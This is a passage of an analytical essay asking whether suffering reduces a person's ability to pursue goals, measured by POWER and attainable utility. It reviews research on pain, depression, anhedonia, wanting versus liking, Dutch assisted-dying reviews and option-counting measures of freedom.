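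We can assess the claim about ability without settling whether functionalism is true, because functionalism wouldn't establish that claim. Brady's definition already gives suffering a role, since it requires the desire for relief to be active in the sufferer's mind. The question is whether suffering could play that role without reducing the sufferer's ability. Suppose a creature has two streams of attention and never needs more than one, whatever its goal. Agony fills the spare stream, where the creature dwells on its injury, longs for relief and searches unsuccessfully for a way to get it. With the other stream, it builds a wall as well as it could without the agony.

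This creature differs internally from a contented one, so a functionalist can accept that it feels worse. A functionalist might object that agony confined to half of a mind isn't the suffering of the whole creature, but this objection is much weaker if the creature remembers the agony, talks about it and would give up almost anything to end it. A functionalist might also object that real agony must interfere with everything else the creature does. Making interference part of suffering's functional role would imply that the creature isn't suffering, but only by defining suffering as disruption again, and we would then need another word for the creature's torment.

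## What pain does to people's capacities

The causal argument was that severe suffering seizes attention, which makes people worse at planning and acting. Physical pain is a good test of this because researchers can start and stop it and compare how well people perform with and without it.

### Pain as an interruption

Most of this research builds on *Pain Demands Attention* (1999), in which the psychologists Eccleston and Crombez described the "interruptive function" of pain. Pain warns of danger, and the warning is of little use unless it interrupts what the person is doing.

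*Pain, decisions, and actions* explains the interruption as competition for a person's limited attention. Pain usually gets priority because ignoring it can be dangerous, and the task gets what is left. Performance drops when the two together need more attention than the person has, so pain should disrupt hard tasks before easy ones. *Phasic and Tonic Pain Differentially Impact the Interruptive Function of Pain* lists intensity, novelty, predictability and threat among the factors that change how disruptive pain is.

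On this account, pain doesn't always cause a loss. Someone whose task needs only half her attention could do it as well as ever while in considerable pain, rather like the imagined creature that keeps its agony in a spare stream of attention. But few people can do everything they want with half their attention, and a goal-agnostic average includes many hard tasks.

### Pain in the laboratory

Experiments mostly find that pain has small effects. *Does experimentally induced pain affect attention?* (Gong, Fan and Luo, 2019) pooled eight studies in which healthy volunteers took attention tests with and without pain. When volunteers had to stay alert for a target over a long stretch, pain slowed their responses by 9 milliseconds (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 14). On tests of *executive attention*, which deals with conflicts between thoughts or responses, pain sped up responses by an estimated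 5 milliseconds, but the interval ran from 69 milliseconds faster to 60 slower. This second estimate came from only two studies, with 57 people in pain, and is compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. Gong and colleagues judged all eight studies to have a high risk of bias.

An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In one of the two studies of executive attention, pain slowed some people down and made others faster. The faster ones may not be counterexamples to the claim that pain impairs everyone in some way, because pain in a laboratory is brief and volunteers can ask for it to stop.

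Experiments have also produced conflicting results about which abilities pain impairs. *The Disruptive Effects of Pain on Complex Cognitive Performance and Executive Control* cites an experiment in which painful heat impaired three of seven kinds of attention, including switching between tasks. But Attridge, Keogh and Eccleston also used painful heat and found no effect on switching.

*The impact of pain on memory* (Forkmann, Dobischat and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that also tested memory. The researchers analysed data from 173 people, some with chronic back pain, some with chronic migraine and some with neither. The participants sorted 60 hard-to-see pictures into living and non-living things. During 40 of the pictures, they received electric shocks to the forehead or lower back for two and a half seconds. The shocks had been adjusted until each person rated them at 70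 on a scale where 100 meant unbearable. Afterwards the participants took a surprise memory test with 60 new pictures mixed in.

Pain didn't make the sorting less accurate, and people were about 60 milliseconds faster when it hurt. But they were worse at recognising the pictures they had seen while in pain, by between 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations. For someone equally inclined to answer "old" and "new", the group averages correspond to about 71% correct for pictures seen without pain and 68% for pictures seen with it. The patients didn't lose more than the healthy participants, although Forkmann and colleagues had expected them to.

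Naturally occurring pain can have larger effects. In *A pilot longitudinal study of decrease in cognitive functions*, women with severe period pain did worse on three of seven tests on a painful day than on a painless one. Their average score on a test of responding to some signals and holding back on others fell from 67 to 59, a large drop. Their scores for remembering lists of items did not change significantly.

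Migraine gives a similar result. In *Is cognitive dysfunction an inevitable outcome in migraine?*, Koçhan Kızılkılıç, Kılboz and Üçler tested 64 patients during and between attacks, and the patients did worse on all six tests during the attacks. This result is harder to interpret, because some of the trouble with thinking starts before the headache, so the pain can't be its cause. According to *Cognitive assessment during the phases of a spontaneous migraine*, trouble with thinking is the most common kind of symptom in the phase before the headache, and 40 per cent of patients report poor concentration after it.

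### Years of pain

People who have been in pain for months or years do somewhat worse than other people on cognitive tests. *Do people with chronic pain have impaired executive function?*, a meta-analysis of 22 studies published up to 2013, reports a small to moderate impairment in executive function, the abilities people use to direct their thinking, but every study had a high risk of bias.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis on the association between chronic low back pain and cognitive function* gives separate figures for four abilities. The last column of the table converts each difference in scores into the average patient's rank among people without back pain, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width.

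| Ability | Difference in standard deviations | Average patient's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 0.33 | 37th |
| Speed of processing | 0.44 | 33rd |
| Working memory | 0.50 | 31st |
| Delayed memory | 0.34 | 37th |

The scores of patients and healthy people overlap a great deal. Even for working memory, a randomly chosen patient would outscore a randomly chosen healthy person about 36 times in 100. Those patients may still have lost some capacity, since nobody knows what they would have scored without pain. The reviewers rate the quality of this evidence as low to very low.

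The evidence is mixed on whether worse pain goes with worse performance, a pattern that would support the causal argument. The back-pain reviewers found the evidence on intensity inconclusive. *A comprehensive review of the supraspinal mechanisms of spinal cord stimulation* cites studies in which only patients with high levels of pain had impaired attention, and only on difficult tasks, as the interruption account predicts. In *History of chronic pain and opioid use is associated with cognitive decline*, people with a history of moderate to severe pain had worse executive function in later life, but those with a history of mild pain didn't. The effect of intensity was barely distinguishable from zero. The effect was about twice as large when the researchers classified people by how much pain had interfered with their lives, but that estimate was also imprecise. *Chronic pain and cognitive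 dysfunction*, a recent review, names the duration of pain, rather than its intensity, as the strongest predictor of decline.

### Drugs, sleep and low mood

Patients with chronic pain often take opioids, sleep badly or are depressed, and any of these could lower their scores. Some studies suggest that opioids dull patients' thinking, while others find that medicated patients do as well as unmedicated ones or better. Researchers can't ethically withhold painkillers to settle the question. In the study of pain histories, past opioid use was associated with worse verbal fluency and past pain with worse executive function, so opioids probably don't fully explain the lower scores.

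That study also adjusted for depressive symptoms and, unusually, for participants' scores on a test of general ability at age 20. The second adjustment matters because people who were already less able might have ended up in jobs that injured them. Pain was still linked to executive function after these adjustments. But the experiment by Forkmann and colleagues suggests that the link can be very weak. They excluded people who had major depression or took high doses of opioids, and gave everyone else a battery of tests without any shocks. The groups differed on only two of 17 measures, and at the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about one such difference on average. Their patients were not the worst affected, since they rated their average pain over the previous month at four to six out of ten.

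Some of these influences are effects of pain, not confounds. If pain keeps a woman awake and lack of sleep ruins her concentration, the pain is responsible, and a researcher who adjusts for sleep removes part of the effect we want to measure. The same is true of depression caused by pain. Opioids are harder to classify, because she wouldn't take them without the pain but could be in pain without taking them.

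The influence could also run the other way. *Executive functioning is associated to everyday interference of pain* reports that patients who were worse at switching and at holding back responses said that pain interfered more with their daily lives, even after adjustment for age, depression and education. Pain may have worn down these abilities, or people who are good at changing plans may be better at arranging their lives around pain.

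### When someone in pain seems to manage

Many people in pain go to work, raise children and make sensible decisions. This doesn't prove that their abilities are unchanged, because such a case might show any of three things.

A translator with severe back pain has *no measurable deficit* if she still translates ten pages a day, makes no more mistakes than before and feels no more tired. If she produces the same ten pages only by concentrating so hard that she has to give up her evening class, she has *a deficit that she overcomes by effort*. If her output drops to six pages but she is still able to sign a contract, she remains *above the legal threshold for competence*.

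The only evidence of unchanged ability would be the absence of a measurable deficit on a test hard enough to reveal a loss. If a woman in pain works as well as ever only by using effort she would otherwise have put into an evening class, her attainable utility averaged over many goals still falls. Her attainable utility for her own goals also falls if she cared about the class. Legal competence is even weaker evidence, because it is a minimum standard and people can lose a great deal of ability before they fall below it.

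In the experiment by Forkmann and colleagues, pain did not make people less accurate at the sorting task, but it did impair their memory of the pictures, a harm we would have missed if we had measured only accuracy. People may have put more effort into the sorting and had less attention to spare for remembering the pictures.

### Deciding during labour

Labour is one of the few situations in which people regularly make medical decisions while in severe pain. *Issues of informed consent for intrapartum trials* describes a survey by Jackson and colleagues of how well 60 women in active labour understood the risks of an epidural, an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body. None of the women had had one. Jackson and colleagues concluded that women in labour were as able to give informed consent as other patients.

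*Women's and midwives' views on the optimum process for informed consent* reports later interviews in which none of the women who had joined a trial during labour could remember the conversation explaining it. Women and midwives both thought that labour can impair the ability to decide, although being in labour doesn't in itself mean that a woman lacks capacity. Epidurals didn't solve the problem, because exhaustion replaced the pain. *Patient perception of consent processes for epidural analgesia in induction of labour* also suggests that pain may stop women from retaining what doctors tell them.

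These findings are compatible with the survey. A woman can understand a risk well enough to make a valid decision and still have forgotten it a week later, much as the laboratory volunteers sorted pictures accurately and then failed to recognise them. Forgetting may not matter for the decision about the epidural, but it would matter for almost any plan that takes more than a few hours.

Choosing an epidural is also an unusually easy test of decision-making in pain, because the decision is about the pain itself. A nurse interviewed for *Nurses' perception of epidural services in a Johannesburg academic setting* said that patients who hear that an injection will take the pain away concentrate on that and don't care about the rest. A harder test would ask a woman between contractions to make a decision unrelated to her pain, such as comparing two pension schemes.

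### Between attacks of cluster headache

Cluster headache causes recurrent attacks of excruciating pain. In the episodic form, periods with attacks alternate with periods without them, while in the chronic form the attacks continue without long breaks. If pain only takes up attention while it lasts, patients should function normally between attacks.

In *Cluster headache and neuropsychological functioning*, Dresler, Lürding and colleagues (2012) compared patients with healthy people on several tests. One was a pencil-and-paper test in which people join numbers in order or, in a harder version, alternate between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B).

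| Group | Numbers only (seconds) | Numbers and letters (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic cluster headache | 31 | 90 |
| Episodic, active period | 30 | 76 |
| Episodic, inactive period | 26 | 61 |
| Migraine | 26 | 58 |
| Healthy | 24 | 51 |

On the harder version, patients with chronic cluster headache took about 75 per cent longer than healthy people. Patients in an active period were also clearly slower, but those in an inactive period didn't differ reliably from the healthy group. Dresler and colleagues found no consistent influence of preventive medication, past depression or drinking. To check whether lost sleep explained the slower times, they compared patients who had attacks only in the daytime with those who had them at night, and found no significant difference.

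Patients may not fully recover in inactive periods. *Cognitive performance in episodic cluster headache* reports that 40 patients tested outside an active period did worse than 40 matched healthy people on every measure but one. Neither study followed the same patients from one period to the next, so the patients might have differed from healthy people before their first attack. Dresler and colleagues caution that slower performance on tests need not show up in everyday behaviour.

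Patients lose options between attacks even if their thinking is unaffected. The American Headache Society describes a survey in which two thirds of patients with cluster headache had worried about their next attack, and about half had avoided something to prevent one. A person who has to plan her life around possible triggers has fewer good options, which lowers the optimal value for any goal the excluded options would have served.

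### How many people say that pain limits them

In *Chronic Pain and High-impact Chronic Pain in U.S. Adults, 2023*, a survey report for the US National Center for Health Statistics, Lucas and Sohi (2024) found that 24.3 per cent of American adults had chronic pain, which they defined as pain on most days or every day over three months. For 8.5 per cent of adults, the pain was *high-impact*, meaning that it also limited their life or work on most days or every day. So nearly two thirds of people with chronic pain didn't say that it limited them that often.

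This is weaker evidence of preserved ability than it seems. The less affected include people whose pain limits them on "some days" and people who get through the day by enormous effort. The two questions also don't measure how bad the pain is, and much of it may be mild.

The survey questions are also about the lives people actually lead, so the answers are more informative about people's own goals than about an average over many goals. A man who gave up climbing years ago because of his knees, and has since lost interest in it, can truthfully answer that pain doesn't limit him. He may attain everything he now wants, but a goal-agnostic measure would still count his inability to climb.

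### Unbearable suffering and a considered request

Dutch law on assisted dying treats severe suffering as compatible with sound judgement. A doctor who ends a patient's life at the patient's request, or helps with a suicide, must meet six requirements, which include being convinced that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement. If unbearable suffering always destroyed the ability to make a considered request, no competent patient's case could meet both requirements.

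Doctors must report every case to regional review committees, known by the Dutch initials RTE. The committees received 10,341 reports in 2025, equal to about 6 per cent of all deaths in the country, according to their annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*. They found that doctors had failed to meet the requirements in seven cases. Five of these concerned how the doctor carried out the procedure, and two concerned consultation with independent colleagues. None was based on a finding that suffering had left the patient unable to make a considered request.

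But the committees review the files after the patient has died, and on these two requirements they ask whether the doctor could reasonably have been convinced, not whether suffering impairs judgement. They also see only the requests that doctors granted. RTE notes that refusals may be more common than approvals, and patients too distressed to make a considered request should be among those refused. Some patients with advanced dementia are no longer competent when they die, and the committees accept a written request made earlier, so these patients may not have been competent while they were suffering.

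A more serious objection is that suffering may distort a request to die. A person in agony may be unable to imagine feeling better, or may want anything that would end the pain within the hour. NL Times, a Dutch news site, describes the 2024 case of a woman whose mental disorder made her see faeces everywhere and clean obsessively. When a broken vertebra stopped her from cleaning, she found life unbearable. The Dutch euthanasia review committee (RTE) ruled that her doctor should have consulted an independent psychiatrist. The RTE automatically gives extra attention to requests that arise from a mental disorder, which acknowledges that the condition causing the suffering can also affect the patient's judgement. *Het RISE-onderzoek*, a Dutch study of why euthanasia has become more common, concludes that assessments of requests still depend heavily on the assessor's professional, moral and personal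 interpretation.

A request motivated by suffering isn't necessarily distorted by it, since unbearable suffering is the reason the law accepts. It is hard to tell a patient who has weighed her prospects from one whose pain has replaced all her other goals, as it might replace Bill's interest in his wall. Doctors try to do this by talking to the patient, often more than once, and by having an independent colleague see her too. Their conclusions are reasonable evidence that many people who suffer unbearably can still understand their situation and decide about it. But this again shows only that their competence is above a threshold. Most of these patients are seriously ill and have lost many abilities, whether or not pain was the cause.

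### The most extreme pain

Hardly any of this research covers the most severe pain. *Cognitive dysfunction during mild to moderate migraine attacks* reports on 259 patients with migraine who were tested at a clinic. Those who arrived with a headache did worse on one test of attention and no worse on another, and whether the headache was mild or moderate made no difference. The researchers excluded everyone with a severe headache because those patients needed pain relief first, so the results don't show how severe pain affects attention.

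Studies of surgical patients provide some indirect evidence. NYSORA's *Pain and delirium* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis that links pain after surgery to delirium, a state of serious confusion, across 30 observational studies with more than 9,000 patients. A delirious patient can't carry out much of a plan, whatever the goal. But the operation, the drugs and the patient's age could each contribute to both the pain and the confusion, and observational studies can't fully separate their effects from the effect of pain.

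We can only extrapolate to the most extreme pain. If attention is limited and more intense pain tends to take up more of it, then at some level of pain there should be almost none left for anything else. The lack of a difference between mild and moderate headaches is only weak evidence against this, since a person can have attention to spare at both levels and none at the next. So the most extreme pain probably takes away nearly all of a person's ability to pursue goals unrelated to it, for as long as it lasts. It may leave some simple or well-practised actions intact and even help with escape.

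How much such agony lowers a score depends mainly on how long it lasts. If pain counts as a limit on what a person can choose, the earlier formula for forced waiting applies, and a single day of agony lowers the POWER of the person with ten activities only from 0.952 to 0.948. Judged by her own goals, the loss could be much greater, for instance if that was the day of her daughter's wedding.

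## Despair and the loss of joy

People in pain usually still want to do things, even when the pain stops them. Despair affects desire itself, so it best supports the claim that suffering impairs agency.

*The World According to Suffering* (Kauppinen 2019) describes suffering, including depression, as a way of seeing one's whole situation. We normally notice what we could do with the things around us, such as sit on a chair. A person who suffers, on this account, feels that her situation calls for change, longs for that change and believes that she can't bring it about. That belief may be false. A man in despair could leave a good job offer unanswered because he is sure that nothing will help. The offer keeps his optimal value high, but his on-policy value drops because it depends on what he will actually do.

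### Thinking during and after depression

Poor concentration and indecision are symptoms of depression, so some people receive the diagnosis partly because their agency is impaired. Cognitive tests measure impairment more independently of the diagnosis. In the meta-analysis *Cognitive impairment in depression*, depressed patients scored between 0.34 and 0.65 standard deviations below healthy people on executive function, memory and attention. The average patient would rank between about the 26th and 37th percentiles of healthy people, close to the figures for chronic back pain.

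The size of the cognitive deficit varies among depressed patients. Thistle's *Study Reveals Significant Cognitive Impairment in Patients With MDD* reports on a meta-analysis that found only small deficits in depressed patients who took no medication. Deficits were moderate to large in older patients and in those whom treatment had not helped.

Reviewers disagree about whether depression impairs planning, the ability most relevant to attainable utility. Kriesche, Woll and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocognitive deficits in depression*, reported that only one study in five found worse planning in depressed patients, but small studies often miss real differences. Arnone, Ramaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of cognitive domains in major depressive disorders*, combined studies that used one standard set of tests and found that patients solved fewer planning puzzles in the minimum number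 of moves. Their scores on this test improved after treatment.

People mostly don't think as well after recovering from despair as they did before it. *Cognitive function following a major depressive episode* (2019) covers 252 studies of people whose depression had lifted. They did worse than healthy people on 55 of 75 measures, usually by a small or medium amount. Ahern, White and Slattery (2025), in *Change in Cognitive Function over the Course of Major Depressive Disorder*, looked at patients tested at least twice, 12 weeks or more apart. On over 95 per cent of measures, any improvement was small, negligible or statistically insignificant, and some of it may have come from practice at the tests.

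People who have had more episodes of depression tend to do worse at planning and remembering. Depression may cause lasting damage, or people who already had these difficulties may be more prone to it. Either way, someone who recovered last year and is now cheerful can have much the same deficit as someone in despair, so present misery can't explain all of the difference between patients and healthy people.

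### How many depressed people have a serious deficit

Averages can hide a minority with serious problems. In *The Frequency of Cognitive Impairment in Patients With Anxiety, Depression, and Bipolar Disorder*, Gualtieri and Morgan (2008) tested memory, attention, flexibility and two kinds of speed in 285 outpatients with depression. They counted people as impaired if they scored at least two standard deviations below the healthy average in two or more of these areas. By this strict standard, 21 per cent of the depressed patients were impaired, compared with 4 per cent of healthy people. However, 61 per cent of the patients had no score that low in any area.

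The share of depressed patients who count as having impaired executive function depends on the cut-off. Kriesche and colleagues cite a study of acute depression that found impairment in 57 per cent of patients, but it counted anyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average as impaired, and about 16 per cent of healthy people score that low on any given test.

Hack, Tozzi and colleagues (2023), in *A Cognitive Biotype of Depression*, used an algorithm to sort 1,008 depressed patients into groups by their cognitive test scores. One group, 27 per cent of the total, was markedly impaired, while another scored well within the healthy range. Clinicians' ratings of severity differed by less than one point between the groups, on a scale that runs to 52, and the patients' own ratings didn't differ overall. The impaired group blamed themselves less. So people who are about equally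 depressed can differ greatly in how well they think. As with chronic pain, though, those who score within the healthy range may still have lost some ability.

Brody and Hughes (2025), in *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults*, analysed a US government survey from 2021 to 2023. Among people with depression, 87.9 per cent said their symptoms made it at least somewhat difficult to work, manage things at home or get along with others, and about 31 per cent said it was very or extremely difficult. The survey identified depression with a symptom checklist that includes tiredness, poor concentration and loss of interest, so people whose symptoms interfere with their lives were more likely to qualify. Even so, about one in eight reported no difficulty.

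Poor thinking doesn't seem to explain most of this difficulty. *Domain specificity and magnitude of cognitive-psychosocial associations in major depressive disorder* (2026), a meta-analysis covering nearly 7,000 people, reports only modest links between test scores and daily functioning. More than half the links were not statistically significant, and there was little evidence that any cognitive ability was related to functioning at work. Tests may miss the main problem because an examiner hands the patient each task and waits for her to finish it, while at home she has to start tasks by herself.

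### Willingness to make an effort

*Anhedonia* is the loss of interest or pleasure in things a person used to enjoy. A person can lose one without the other, and psychologists have designed tasks that focus on the loss of interest.

Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009), in *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, introduced a widely used task and tried it on 61 students. As *When effort pays off* describes it, people repeatedly choose between an easy job, pressing a button 30 times with the index finger, and a hard one, pressing it 100 times with the little finger of the weaker hand. The hard job pays more, but the payment isn't certain, so people also have to consider the odds. Depressed people choose the hard job less often.

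The result is difficult to interpret, because 100 presses are harder for some people than for others. Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, avoided this problem by adjusting the task to each person's strength. Each of 80 offers showed a tree with 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples, which stood for points. Participants could refuse the offer or try to win the points by squeezing a handle for three seconds at 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of their own maximum force. None of the participants was taking medication.

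People who were depressed or had recovered from depression accepted fewer offers than people who had never been depressed. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations, which would put the average person in the first group at about the 35th percentile of the second. But they could squeeze just as hard, and they succeeded just as often when they accepted an offer. A statistical model of their choices suggested that they were less ready to accept any offer, but didn't value the apples less or mind extra effort more.

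This is close to a laboratory demonstration that on-policy value can fall without optimal value falling, since the apples were within reach and fewer people took them. If depressed people had found squeezing more unpleasant, refusing might have been the best choice by their own goals. A general reluctance that doesn't depend on the effort or the reward is harder to justify that way. The evidence is limited, though, because the clearest differences were from healthy relatives of depressed people, who accepted the most offers, and because recovered people were at least as reluctant as depressed ones. As in the cognitive tests, the impairment persisted after recovery.

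Valton and colleagues also cite several studies in which depressed people enjoyed pleasant things in the moment nearly as much as other people did. Many depressed people may therefore lose more of their interest in pleasant things than of their capacity to enjoy them.

### What became of learned helplessness

The best-known theory of how suffering destroys motivation came from experiments on dogs in the 1960s. Martin Seligman, Steven Maier and Bruce Overmier gave some dogs electric shocks that the animals could stop by pressing a panel with their heads. Other dogs received the same shocks for the same length of time but could not stop them. Later the experimenters put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks soon learned to jump, but most of the other dogs put up with the shocks. Seligman and Maier concluded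 that these dogs had learned that their actions were useless, and Seligman proposed this *learned helplessness* as a model of depression.

Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed the theory in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*. Later work on rats convinced them that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged suffering and that animals instead learn that they *have* control. The passivity depends on a group of serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which part of the prefrontal cortex quiets when animals learn they have control. Maier's group tested this by switching off the prefrontal area in rats that could stop their shocks. Those rats later behaved as if they had never had control. When the researchers activated the same area in rats that couldn't stop their shocks, the rats later escaped normally.

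The revised theory of learned helplessness in one way strengthens the case that suffering impairs agency, because it makes passivity the default response to prolonged suffering. But animals that could stop the shocks received the same shocks as those that couldn't, and they kept their ability to act. Uncontrollable shocks may feel worse, so the two groups may not have suffered equally. Still, the experiments give no reason to think that a given amount of pain must produce a given loss of agency.

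Like the depressed volunteers with their apples, the helpless dogs had an option they didn't use. The barrier was still low enough to jump, and when Seligman and Maier dragged the dogs across it on a lead, the dogs eventually began to escape by themselves.

### Wanting and liking

Despair mostly weakens the desire to act, so a measure of conduct can detect it. Lost joy is harder to detect this way. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that the brain processes *wanting* a reward (being drawn to it) partly separately from *liking* it (taking pleasure in receiving it).

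Researchers can measure wanting by how much an animal eats or how hard it works for food. Berridge measures liking by facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson destroyed the cells that supply dopamine, a chemical messenger, to much of the rat forebrain. The rats stopped eating, even with food available, and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar water into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. Before this, many scientists had thought that dopamine produced pleasure.

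Over the following years, Berridge and various colleagues changed wanting and liking in other ways.

| What the experimenters did | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed dopamine cells in rats | Almost disappeared | Normal |
| Stimulated the rat hypothalamus electrically | Rats ate more | No increase |
| Bred mice with extra dopamine between brain cells | Mice ran to sweet food more readily | No increase |
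| Put an opioid drug into a tiny part of the rat nucleus accumbens | Rats ate more | Increased |
| Damaged the rat ventral pallidum | Rats stopped eating | Rats gaped at sugar as if it were bitter |

In the first three rows, wanting changed while liking stayed the same or nearly so, and in the last two, both changed together. None of these experiments eliminated liking while leaving wanting intact, the result that would count most clearly against a measure of ability. Lip-licking doesn't prove conscious pleasure, so the results apply to human joy only by analogy.

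### Turner on losing one or the other

In a 2019 discussion of *Attainable Utility Theory*, a reader pointed out that "want" can mean several things and asked whether the choice matters. Turner answered by imagining the loss of each of Berridge's two systems, liking and wanting. Losing liking forever seemed "pretty terrible, but not maximally negatively impactful", because he had preferences about the world as well as about how much he enjoyed his life. Losing wanting seemed more like losing a good deal of executive function. He could still find value in life, and good things might still happen, but his own actions would be less likely to bring them about.

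Turner admitted that this was "still cheating", because he was using his preferences to judge the loss of systems that help make up those preferences. But the reply fits the distinction between optimal and on-policy value well. He suggested that liking and endorsement bear on how good things are, while wanting helps predict what he will do.

In the 1980s the neurologist Dominique Laplane described something like the second loss in patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. They would sit for hours doing nothing, but they weren't sad and didn't complain of boredom. Their intelligence was largely intact, and they could carry out tasks when someone prompted them. Their on-policy value was very low for almost any goal, although they hardly suffered.

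Turner cares about enjoying his life, so by his own goals he would lose something if he stopped wanting things or stopped liking them. But if we average over goals that have nothing to do with enjoyment, a measure of ability that accounts for how a person actually behaves will reflect the loss of wanting but not the loss of liking.

### Emotional blunting

Some people who take antidepressants report a milder loss of joy. Guy Goodwin and colleagues surveyed 669 patients on these drugs for *Emotional Blunting with Antidepressant Treatments* (2017), and 46 per cent said their emotions had become blunted. Those who felt more blunted also tended to be more depressed, so the illness may have caused some of the blunting.

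Experiments on healthy volunteers avoid that problem. For *Chronic Escitalopram in Healthy Volunteers Has Specific Effects on Reinforcement Sensitivity* (2023), Langley and colleagues gave 32 people a common antidepressant and 34 people a placebo for at least three weeks. The two groups did equally well on tests of memory, flexibility and self-control. But in one task, where people had to work out which of two options usually won and the odds later switched, wins and losses had less influence on the later choices of people taking the drug than on those of people taking the placebo.

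The experiment measured how people used rewards, not how much they enjoyed them, so its result may not be a case of reduced feeling with intact thinking, which a measure of ability would miss. Someone who responds less to winning will choose the better option less reliably, which may slightly lower her on-policy value.

*Diminished Neural Processing of Aversive and Rewarding Stimuli During SSRI Treatment* (McCabe et al., 2010) came closer to measuring pleasure. Volunteers took an antidepressant or a placebo for a week and were then given chocolate in a brain scanner. One of the drugs, citalopram, reduced the response in brain areas that process reward, but the volunteers didn't rate the chocolate as any less pleasant. So the experiments support the patients' reports only indirectly, and blunting may affect motivation as well as joy.

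### A town where nobody enjoys anything

Suppose the residents of a town wake up one morning unable to enjoy anything. They feel no pain or sadness. They keep all their skills and want the same things as strongly as before. The baker still gets up at four and makes good bread, and parents still read to their children.

If the residents feel nothing unpleasant, they aren't suffering in Brady's sense, but they have still lost much of what most people live for. We can use the earlier example of someone with ten lasting activities and random goals that don't depend on feelings to compare them with people who have stopped wanting things instead.

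| Resident | POWER | POWER given actual conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Enjoys nothing but wants as before | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Enjoys things but wants nothing | 0.909 | 0.500 |

The last resident scores 0.5 because she does the same thing whatever her goal is. Ordinary POWER reflects neither loss, because the best plan is still available to all three residents. The version that accounts for conduct reflects only the loss of wanting.

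If the states included enjoyment, POWER would fall a little when the residents lost all joy. But it would fall by the same amount if they could never stop enjoying things, as with permanent pain and permanent bliss.

Other measures of ability would also miss the loss of joy. The joyless residents would accept as many apples as before, and they could truthfully tell Brody and Hughes's interviewers that they had no difficulty at work or at home. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power would stay the same, or even rise if pleasure had sometimes distracted the residents and losing it helped them concentrate.

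Scoring the residents by their own goals gives a different result. As with Bill and Carol's pain, a baker who cares only about the bread loses no utility, while one who also wants to enjoy the day loses some.

### Whether wanting would last

A natural objection is that this town couldn't last. We learn what to want partly by enjoying it, so people who enjoyed nothing would gradually stop trying. A measure of what they actually do would then detect the loss of joy after all.

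Some experiments support this objection. The rats with damage to the ventral pallidum lost liking and stopped eating. In *Dopaminergic and Opioidergic Regulation During Anticipation and Consumption of Social and Nonsocial Rewards*, Korb and colleagues (2020) gave volunteers naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors. Volunteers on the drug showed less pleasure in their faces when they received rewards they liked, and they put less physical effort into getting food. Their own ratings of wanting and liking didn't change.

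But animals can want things they have never liked. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Michael Robinson and Berridge (2013) squirted disgustingly salty water into rats' mouths whenever a lever appeared, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had never enjoyed salt that strong.

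In *The Central Amygdala Recruits Mesocorticolimbic Circuitry for Pursuit of Reward or Pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) stimulated part of the amygdala whenever rats touched a rod that gave them electric shocks. The rats repeatedly went back to touch it. In *The Reinforcing and Subjective Effects of Morphine in Post-Addicts*, by Lamb and colleagues (1991), former drug users kept pressing a lever to earn a dose of morphine so low that they reported no effect from it.

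These cases show that wanting doesn't need liking at every moment, but not that ordinary, sensible motivation could last for decades without liking. In each case the wanting was either artificial or a result of past drug use, and rats that keep returning to an electrified rod are not behaving competently. The residents would need wanting that still led them to food, work and friends. More encouragingly, *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* reports that people with high levels of anhedonia who weren't clinically depressed used as much physical force to get rewards as people with low levels. But they had presumably not lost all pleasure, and a short laboratory task takes little commitment.

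In human beings, wanting would most likely weaken once liking is gone, but nobody knows how fast, and the speed would greatly affect the score. Suppose that a resident enjoys nothing from the first morning, that her wanting stays intact for some years and then vanishes, and that each year counts for 5 per cent less than the one before. Her score for actual conduct is about 0.52 if her wanting vanishes after one year and about 0.66 if it lasts ten years. If it never fades, her score stays at 0.909.

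Even if losing joy always made people lose motivation, the measure would detect only the loss of motivation. A drug that kept the residents working hard for the rest of their lives would fully restore their score, though they still wouldn't enjoy anything.

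## How measures of freedom and capability treat pain

Economists and political philosophers encountered the problem of how to treat pain when measuring freedom long before anyone defined POWER. Some wanted to measure how free people are without judging what they do with their freedom. The simplest such measure counts options, so it assigns as much freedom to a list of painful options as to an equally long list of pleasant ones.

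### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for ranking *menus*, sets of options from which a person can choose one, by how much freedom of choice they offer.

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. If the same new option joins two menus, or the same shared option leaves both, their ranking doesn't change.

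Only one consistent ranking satisfies all three, and it simply counts the options. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive".

The axioms imply that pain makes no difference. Suppose one woman can garden or play chess without pain, while another can do the same two things only in agony. By the first axiom, painless gardening alone ties with gardening in agony alone. By the third axiom, they still tie when we add painless chess to both menus. Likewise, painless chess alone ties with chess in agony alone, and they still tie when we add gardening in agony to both. The first woman's menu therefore ties with a menu of painless chess and gardening in agony, which ties with the second woman's menu. This is the same as the painful-copy result, but it doesn't use a lottery over goals.

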